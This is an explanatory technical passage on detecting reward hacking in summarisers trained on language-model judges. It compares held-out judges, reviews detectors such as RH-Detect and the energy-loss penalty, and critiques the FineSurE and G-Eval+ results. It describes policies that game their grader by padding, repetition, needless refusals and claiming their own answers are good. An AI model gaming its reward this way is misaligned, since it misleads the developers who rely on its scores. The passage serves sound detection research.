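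Decisions about individual texts need more than one judge. Pan and colleagues found that, on human-labelled cases, four judges were right 97% of the time when they all agreed, but the majority was right only 70% of the time when they disagreed. A developer could accept unanimous verdicts, send the rest to people, and have people check a sample of the unanimous ones for shared mistakes. The human-checked samples need to be largest for style and role-playing, where judges are least reliable.

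## Detecting gaming with a judge kept out of training

A developer who suspects reward hacking can score the policy's texts with a held-out judge and check whether those scores rise along with the training judge's. The developer can also show a language model one text at a time and ask whether the text games its grader. The most informative case for summaries is *Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking*, in which Hongye Liu, Liang Ding and Ricardo Henao (2026) trained summarisers on FineSurE's scores and checked them with G-Eval+. Most of the gain on FineSurE came from higher conciseness scores, but conciseness scores on G-Eval+ did not rise. It isn't clear from the paper's tables whether this was reward hacking or a difference in how the two judges define conciseness.

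### Comparing gains on two judges

Judges use different scales, so it helps to divide each gain by the standard deviation of that judge's scores before training. Suppose the training judge's average rises by 0.10 when its scores have a standard deviation of 0.20, and the held-out judge's rises by 0.10 when its scores have a standard deviation of 0.80. The gains are then 0.5 and 0.125 standard deviations. Each has three parts:

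training judge's gain = real improvement + shared error + training judge's own error

held-out judge's gain = real improvement + shared error + held-out judge's own error

Subtracting the held-out judge's gain from the training judge's gain cancels the real improvement and the errors both judges share. Training does not directly reward the policy for exploiting the held-out judge's own errors, so the difference mostly reflects how far the policy has exploited the training judge's own errors. A falling held-out score alongside a rising training score is a strong sign of gaming. Equal gains are weaker evidence of real improvement, because both judges may be overrating the same thing.

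Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, trained models on a reward model's scores and had GPT-4, as a separate judge, compare their outputs with the starting model's throughout training. With plain reinforcement learning, the trained model's win rate fell sharply late in training, both on chat and on summaries of Reddit posts. A penalty on length reduced the fall. A penalty for moving away from the starting model prevented most of it but also limited the improvement.

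GPT-4's verdicts on the finished summarisers were close to people's. In one comparison of two training methods, people preferred the new method's summary 51% of the time and the older method's 20% of the time, and the rest were ties. GPT-4's figures were 57% and 18%. However, Miao and colleagues tuned the new method's main setting for the best results, and they used GPT-4's verdicts to test that setting. This mildly optimised the method for GPT-4, so GPT-4 was no longer a fully held-out judge.

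The new method relied on a warning sign inside the policy. The researchers define the energy of a layer's input or output as the sum of the absolute values of its numbers. Energy loss is the input's energy minus the output's. In the final layer, this loss grew during training, and it was especially large for replies that GPT-4 had labelled as hacked. The method therefore subtracts a penalty from the reward:

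η × |energy loss in the trained model − energy loss in the starting model|,

where η sets the strength of the penalty. Miao and colleagues also proved that, below a certain threshold, a larger energy loss lowers an upper limit on how much a reply can depend on its prompt. A lower limit doesn't force the reply to become less relevant, so the evidence for the warning sign is mainly experimental.

### Asking a model to find the gaming

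Miao and colleagues got those labels by giving GPT-4 a chat prompt, a reply and three signs of hacking: a lot of irrelevant material, refusal of a harmless request, and heavy repetition. GPT-4 answered yes or no, or "invalid" if it was very unsure. Its labels agreed with those of two expert annotators on 97.5% of 200 replies. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the replies were hacked. If 5% were, a detector that always answered "no" would agree with the experts 95% of the time.

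The same approach failed on summaries. Miao and colleagues found that GPT-4, given a simple instruction, could not identify hacked summaries precisely. They instead used InfoRM, a reward model that places hacked texts far from ordinary ones in its internal representation. Its labels agreed with the experts' on 95% of 200 summaries. The hacked summaries were too detailed, included irrelevant material or repeated the post. Excess detail is a matter of degree, which may explain why GPT-4 could usefully compare two summaries but could not precisely label a single one.

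Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *RH-Detect*, tested detectors on a much wider range of hacking. They combined eleven public datasets and tested six language models as detectors on 5,021 responses from six of those datasets, including writing tasks, programming tasks and long records of models using software tools. Each detector read the task and the response, then estimated the probability that the response was reward hacking. The table shows results for the five detectors tested on all six datasets. Style gaming means padding or embellishing a text to get a better grade.

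| Detector | Accuracy | Clean responses wrongly flagged | Accuracy on style gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 93.4% | 2.2% | 94.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 93.1% | 3.5% | 95.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 89.9% | 6.4% | 91.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 86.1% | 6.2% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 75.3% | 35.3% | 66.2% |

Even the best of these rates would produce many false alarms when hacking is rare. If about half of the test responses were hacked, Gemini's figures imply that it caught roughly 89% of them. If 2% of a policy's 10,000 summaries were hacked, Gemini would correctly flag about 178 and wrongly flag about 216, so most of its flags would be wrong.

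The share of flagged texts is more useful than any single flag, because a developer can correct it for known error rates:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate).

If the flagged share rises from 4% before training to 30% after, the estimated true share rises from about 2% to 32%. This assumes that the detector's error rates are the same on the policy's texts as they were in the test. A developer would need to have people check that assumption.

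Accuracy on summaries could be much lower than in the table. The largest source of test responses was School of Reward Hacks, whose prompts include the measure that a response could exploit. In one example, the grader scores a recommendation letter partly by counting positive words, and the hacked letter is full of needless superlatives. Including the measure in the prompt gives a detector a strong clue. A request to summarise an article contains no such clue about FineSurE, and a summary that exploits FineSurE's counting may look like ordinary fluent prose.

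Training a detector did not reliably help. Quan and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on five of the six datasets at a time and tested it on the one left out. Its average AUC rose from 0.86 to 0.90, but its AUC fell from 0.87 to 0.73 on School of Reward Hacks, which is probably the closest dataset to gaming a judge of writing.

### Training a summariser on FineSurE's scores

The training data for the FineSurE experiment came from an earlier paper, *Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback*. In it, Song, Yun and colleagues (2024) built FeedSum, a collection of about 125,000 summaries by 13 language models. They scored every summary with FineSurE, running on Llama 3 70B, and used DPO to train Llama 3 8B on pairs of summaries, producing a summariser called SummLLaMA. In each pair, the better summary averaged at least 80% across faithfulness, completeness and conciseness, and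 the worse one scored at least 20 points lower.

Liu, Ding and Henao wanted a summariser that users could also steer. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B on FeedSum's news articles, how-to articles and everyday conversations. The prompt asks the model to prioritise either completeness or conciseness, or to balance the two. For each document, training uses 14 summaries from FeedSum and one newly generated by the policy. Training minimises the sum of three losses.

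The ranking loss teaches the policy to find better summaries more probable. Write s for the average log-probability per token that the policy gives a summary, and sort the 15 summaries from best to worst by their FineSurE scores. For every pair in which summary k ranks above summary j, the loss adds

max(0, s_j − s_k + 0.5 × (j − k)).

If two neighbours have s = −1.0 and s = −1.2, the policy already ranks the better one higher, but the pair still adds 0.3 to the ranking loss because the required gap is 0.5. The required gap between the best and worst summaries is 7, which makes a typical token in the best about 1,100 times as probable as one in the worst. Few pairs of readable summaries could differ that much. This may be why training with the ranking loss alone made the policy repeat itself so often that Liu, Ding and Henao left that version out of their quality comparison.

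The order of the summaries depends on the request. When the user wants completeness, the total is

completeness + conciseness + 0.1 × (completeness − conciseness),

which is the same as giving completeness a weight of 1.1 and conciseness 0.9. The weights swap when the user wants conciseness. For a balanced summary, the total is the sum minus 0.1 times the gap between the scores, so scores of 0.9 and 0.1 total 0.92, while two scores of 0.5 total 1.0. Faithfulness does not count in the main experiment.

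The score loss compares the policy's own summary with the best of the 15:

max(0, best summary's total − own summary's total) × e^s,

where s belongs to the policy's own summary. FineSurE gives only a number, with no indication of how to change the text to improve it. Training therefore reduces this loss by making low-scoring summaries less probable.

The control loss has the same form but replaces the total with the ratio of completeness to conciseness. When the user wants completeness, it discourages summaries whose ratio is below the highest in the group. However, the ratio can rise because a summary got worse. A summary that scores 0.8 on both dimensions has a ratio of 1, while one that scores 0.6 for completeness and 0.3 for conciseness has a ratio of 2. The control loss favors the second, even though it is less complete and less concise. The other two losses limit this problem because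 they reward the total.

### How far the summarisers respond to a request

Liu, Ding and Henao measure control with the logarithm of the same ratio, which is positive when a summary scores higher on completeness and negative when it scores higher on conciseness. When the user wants conciseness, their formula raises the logarithm to the power −1, which would turn −0.5 into −2. The values in their tables fit a change of sign instead, so the formula is probably a misprint. The table below leaves the sign unchanged, so the difference between its first two columns is how far the request moves a model's value on FineSurE.

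| Model | Asked for completeness | Asked for conciseness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, untuned | 0.38 | −0.31 | 0.69 |
| Llama, tuned | 0.15 | −0.62 | 0.77 |
| SummLLaMA | −0.11 | −0.86 | 0.75 |
| Qwen, untuned | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.39 |
| Qwen, tuned | 0.05 | −0.39 | 0.44 |
| Mistral, untuned | 0.36 | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| Mistral, tuned | 0.02 | −0.30 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4o | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.54 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.71 | −0.08 | 0.79 |

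Training barely changed how much the models' summaries differed between a request for completeness and a request for conciseness. It mostly shifted the summaries towards conciseness under both requests. SummLLaMA's summaries differed between the two requests almost exactly as much as those of Liu, Ding and Henao's own tuned Llama, although they describe SummLLaMA as poorly controllable because it favours conciseness even when asked for completeness. The summaries from Gemini, which they did not train, differed slightly more than those of either model.

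The small gain for Llama also depends on which summaries are included. For these two requests, Liu, Ding and Henao exclude summaries with full marks on both dimensions, reasoning that they can't be improved. These made up 19% of the tuned Llama's summaries when it was asked for completeness and 31% when it was asked for conciseness. If they are included with a log ratio of 0, the tuned model's difference is about 0.53, below the untuned model's 0.58. The control loss seems to have had little effect. A Llama trained on that loss alone had the same difference as the untuned model, 0.69, and adding it to the other two losses raised the difference from 0.72 to 0.77.

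### The trade-off between completeness and conciseness

The case for a steerable summariser depends on a conflict between completeness and conciseness, which Liu, Ding and Henao tried to measure on 13,348 FeedSum summaries. They dropped the summaries that scored 0 on both dimensions or 1 on both, then kept those with at least one score above a threshold. As they raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9, the Spearman correlation between the two dimensions fell from −0.04 to −0.85 on FineSurE and from −0.19 to −0.95 on G-Eval+.

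This method exaggerates the conflict. Removing every summary with two low scores leaves many with one high and one lower score, which creates a negative correlation even when the scores are unrelated. If the two scores were independent and spread evenly from 0 to 1, the same filter would give a correlation of −0.33 at a threshold of 0.5 and −0.67 at 0.9. Dropping the perfect summaries makes the correlation even more negative.

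Liu, Ding and Henao also looked at the Pareto frontier, the set of summaries that no other summary beats on one dimension without losing on the other. On FineSurE, conciseness fell by 1.8 points for each extra point of completeness along the frontier. A Pareto frontier slopes downwards by definition, so its slope measures the trade-off among the best summaries but isn't evidence of one among typical summaries.

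Training on one dimension at a time is a better test. When Song, Yun and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on conciseness alone, its FineSurE conciseness rose from 0.45 to 0.89 and its completeness fell from 0.58 to 0.49. Training on completeness alone raised completeness to 0.64 and lowered conciseness only to 0.44. The two dimensions therefore conflict, but on this judge a policy can gain much conciseness while losing little completeness, so a policy rewarded for their sum can easily raise its reward by favoring conciseness.

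### Where FineSurE and G-Eval+ disagree

The next table gives the scores when the prompt asked for a balanced summary. In these tests, GPT-4o produced FineSurE's scores, which run from 0 to 1. G-Eval+ ratings run from 1 to 5. Each overall score is the average of the harmonic means of completeness and conciseness.

| Model | FineSurE completeness | FineSurE conciseness | FineSurE overall | G-Eval+ completeness | G-Eval+ conciseness | G-Eval+ overall |
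|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, untuned | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 3.06 | 3.94 | 3.35 |
| Llama, tuned | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 3.19 | 3.89 | 3.42 |
| SummLLaMA | 0.68 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 2.84 | 3.82 | 3.18 |
| Qwen, untuned | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 2.87 | 3.95 | 3.23 |
| Qwen, tuned | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 3.13 | 3.95 | 3.40 |
| Mistral, untuned | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 3.24 | 3.98 | 3.49 |
| Mistral, tuned | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 2.93 | 3.96 | 3.29 |
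| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 3.67 | 4.15 | 3.82 |

Tuning raised Llama's overall score by 0.45 standard deviations on FineSurE but by only 0.09 on G-Eval+. Qwen gained about the same on both (0.24 and 0.22), which is the best evidence in the table of a real improvement. Mistral gained 0.23 on FineSurE and lost 0.29 on G-Eval+. When discussing the G-Eval+ results, Liu, Ding and Henao report the improvements for Llama and Qwen but do not mention Mistral's drop.

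The judges disagree mainly on conciseness. All four models trained on FineSurE's scores score 0.10 to 0.28 higher than the untuned models on FineSurE conciseness, but the same or slightly lower on G-Eval+ conciseness. On completeness, the judges agree that the tuned Llama is a little better than the untuned one and that SummLLaMA and the tuned Mistral are worse.

The judges' conciseness scores also respond differently to a change in the request. When the request to the tuned Llama changes from completeness to conciseness, its conciseness score rises from 0.64 to 0.92 on FineSurE but only from 3.87 to 3.90 on G-Eval+. The untuned Llama shows a similar gap, rising from 0.52 to 0.76 on FineSurE and from 3.92 to 3.95 on G-Eval+, so the gap alone is not a sign that the tuned model has learned to exploit FineSurE. G-Eval+ conciseness barely responds to this kind of change, with or without training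 on FineSurE, and its average stays between 3.66 and 4.16 across all the models and requests.

G-Eval+ does detect the change in completeness. The tuned Llama's average rating drops from 3.54 to 2.86 when the request changes from completeness to conciseness, and the untuned model's drops from 3.51 to 2.79. The held-out judge's ratings therefore support the claim that a user can control completeness, but provide no evidence that training improved that control. These averages are safer to rely on than the control ratios that Liu, Ding and Henao report for G-Eval+, because some of the ratios don't match the averages. For example, Gemini's ratings of 3.70 and 3.86 should give a log ratio close to zero, but the table has −0.29.

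### Reward hacking or a different definition

Noise could easily produce Llama's gain of 0.07 on G-Eval+, because with 600 test documents the difference between two average ratings has a standard error of about 0.04. Noise is a poor explanation for Mistral's fall of 0.20 or for the rise in FineSurE scores.

SummLLaMA's low rating is harder to interpret because it was trained from Llama 3 8B, while the untuned model in the table is Llama 3.1 8B. SummLLaMA's 3.18 is lower than the untuned model's 3.35, but part of that gap may have existed before training. The tuned Llama, Qwen and Mistral can each be compared with their own starting model in the table.

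G-Eval+'s scales could fail to show an improvement in conciseness. If nearly every competent summary gets a rating close to 4, a summary that loses one unnecessary sentence may still get a 4. This limitation can't explain Mistral's lower overall rating, which came from a drop in completeness from 3.24 to 2.93.

Different definitions probably account for much of the gap. FeedSum's scores use key facts from reference summaries, which are sometimes very short. The how-to references average under seven words and 1.4 key facts. When a reference has only one key fact, a single sentence containing it gets full marks for both completeness and conciseness. On how-to articles, SummLLaMA's balanced summaries scored 0.90 for completeness and 1.00 for conciseness. G-Eval+ doesn't use a list of key facts, so it may reasonably give the same sentence a low completeness rating. A developer whose users want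 one-line summaries would prefer FineSurE's scores.

The remaining possibility is that the policies learned to pack more into each sentence, which FineSurE's conciseness score does not penalise. Liu, Ding and Henao's sample outputs are consistent with this. Their tuned model summarised the paper's abstract in four sentences when asked for completeness, two when asked for balance, and one when asked for conciseness. The single sentence has 37 words, with several clauses joined by commas, and the two balanced sentences average 30 words. One example can't show that the model usually does this, and the untuned model may write the same way.

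Of the 11 models with balanced scores from both judges, seven had no training on FineSurE's scores in these experiments. Excluding ties, the judges agreed on which model was better in 11 of the 18 pairs among those seven, but in only 12 of the 33 pairs with at least one FineSurE-trained model. One would expect this drop in agreement if the trained models had exploited errors or preferences peculiar to FineSurE. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the pairs overlap and the models are few.

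When the two judges disagree, neither is clearly more reliable. Song, Su and colleagues found that FineSurE agreed with human scores for completeness and conciseness better than adapted versions of G-Eval did, but people had based those scores on key facts, as FineSurE does. Lee, Yun and colleagues found that G-Eval+ usually matched human scores better than ROUGE and BERTScore, but did about the same on reports, medical papers and science fiction. Both comparisons used summaries from models that had not been trained on either judge, so they don't show which judge to believe about a policy trained on one of them.

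A simple test would help separate the explanations. The developer could split the tuned model's long sentences into short ones, without changing their content, and score them again. A large drop in FineSurE conciseness would show that the gain depended on sentence length. Counting words per sentence before and after training would show whether the model's sentences had become longer.

### Other scores and claims

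Liu, Ding and Henao also scored the Llama models with the original G-Eval for consistency, coherence, fluency and relevance. These scores could have revealed damage to qualities that FineSurE doesn't measure, but the nine fluency averages can't be averages of ordinary ratings, because they run from 0.33 to 0.85 and the lowest rating is 1. The software may have counted unreadable replies as 0. Or it may have multiplied each rating by its probability when the available probabilities didn't add up to 1. If they added up to 0.4, a summary rated 2 would score 0.8.

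Whatever the cause, it may affect the other three columns too. Coherence averages under 2.2 for every model, which is implausibly low for fluent modern summaries. If the fault is the same for all models, comparisons between them may still be informative. The tuned Llama beats SummLLaMA in 11 of 12 comparisons. Liu, Ding and Henao call its improvement over the untuned Llama clear, but the gain is mostly in relevance, which rose by 0.12 to 0.16. The other differences are all under 0.1, and three are losses.

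The paper's conclusion that the tuned models outperform commercial systems at balancing quality and control is also too broad. GPT-4-turbo had a higher overall FineSurE score than the tuned Llama under all three requests (for example, 0.81 against 0.76 for balanced summaries). Its G-Eval+ ratings were also higher throughout, and it changed its summaries in the direction the user asked.

The main training did not reward faithfulness. Llama's average faithfulness score on FineSurE was 0.82 both before and after tuning, and Qwen's stayed at 0.85. Mistral's fell from 0.90 to 0.81, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the method maintains high faithfulness, although its score on G-Eval+ stayed at 0.92. The FineSurE table contains an error, because one entry lists an average of 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.42, and scores between 0 and 1 with that average can't have a standard deviation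 above 0.40.

### What people found

Song, Yun and colleagues also ran a human evaluation of SummLLaMA. They took ten documents from each of FeedSum's seven sources and had six models summarise them, for 420 summaries in total. Three crowd workers checked each summary for factual errors and matched its sentences to a list of key facts. The table compares the human scores with FineSurE's for Llama 3 8B and for SummLLaMA, which is the same model after training. FineSurE's scores come from a larger set of documents.

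| Dimension | People, before | People, after | FineSurE, before | FineSurE, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.902 | 0.980 | 0.864 | 0.931 |
| Completeness | 0.636 | 0.697 | 0.583 | 0.614 |
| Conciseness | 0.784 | 0.959 | 0.450 | 0.659 |
| Average | 0.774 | 0.879 | 0.632 | 0.735 |

The average rose by almost the same amount on both, 0.105 and 0.103. This is good evidence that SummLLaMA did not simply learn to make Llama 3 70B mark missing key facts as present. It also supports the increase in faithfulness, since people checked the sentences themselves.

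However, the workers did not say which summaries they preferred. They made the same judgments that FineSurE's language model makes, and the researchers calculated scores from their answers using FineSurE's fractions. A 60-word sentence containing one key fact would therefore get full marks for conciseness with human answers too. This evaluation tests the language model inside the judge but not the judge's formula, where G-Eval+ and FineSurE differ most.

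The same experiment shows that the quality of the training judge matters. When Song, Yun and colleagues trained on single overall ratings from Llama 3 8B, the faithfulness score from human raters fell from 0.902 to 0.868. Training on G-Eval-style ratings of the three dimensions from Llama 3 70B raised the average human score to 0.819, well below the 0.879 from training on FineSurE's scores. Part of FineSurE's lead may be because the human scores used FineSurE's definitions.

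Liu, Ding and Henao ran a smaller human test of control. They used 60 pairs of summaries, each pair written by the tuned Llama for the same document under two different requests. Five annotators each judged which summary was more complete in 20 pairs, 10 of which were the same for everyone. On average, they chose the summary written under the request for greater completeness 85% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and individual annotators ranged from 65% to 95%. Agreement between annotators on the 10 shared pairs averaged 0.64 on Cohen's kappa.

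The two summaries in each pair had the same number of sentences, so the annotators could not simply choose the one with more, but they could still have chosen the one with longer sentences. The result is consistent with the scores from both automatic judges, and indicates that a request for completeness has an effect readers can notice. The test did not cover conciseness. It also did not include the untuned Llama, so it can't show whether tuning improves the summaries. The untuned model might have done just as well, since its completeness score moved about as far on G-Eval+.

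### Errors that both judges share

A held-out judge can differ from the training judge in its language model, its scoring method or both, and each change exposes different errors. Song, Yun and colleagues rescored their summaries with FineSurE running on GPT-4o instead of Llama 3 70B and found the same overall trends. That check can expose Llama's misreadings, but a summary that exploits the sentence count will score just as well under GPT-4o. G-Eval+ uses a different scoring method, so it can help test FineSurE's scoring formula. But if both judges run on the same language model, a false statement that the model accepts will pass both.

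A held-out judge that differs from the training judge in both method and model is safer, but it still misses gaming when the same trick works on both judges. This happened with the policies that learned to refuse harmless requests and to claim that their own answers were good.

A developer can look for errors that the two judges share by adding known faults to copies of the trained policy's summaries. The developer might change a name in one copy, remove a key fact from another, and join all the sentences into one in a third. If the held-out judge scores a damaged copy as highly as the original, its agreement with the training judge is no evidence that the policy is free of that fault. The check covers only faults that the developer thinks of, so people still need to read some of the highest-scoring summaries without a list of criteria.
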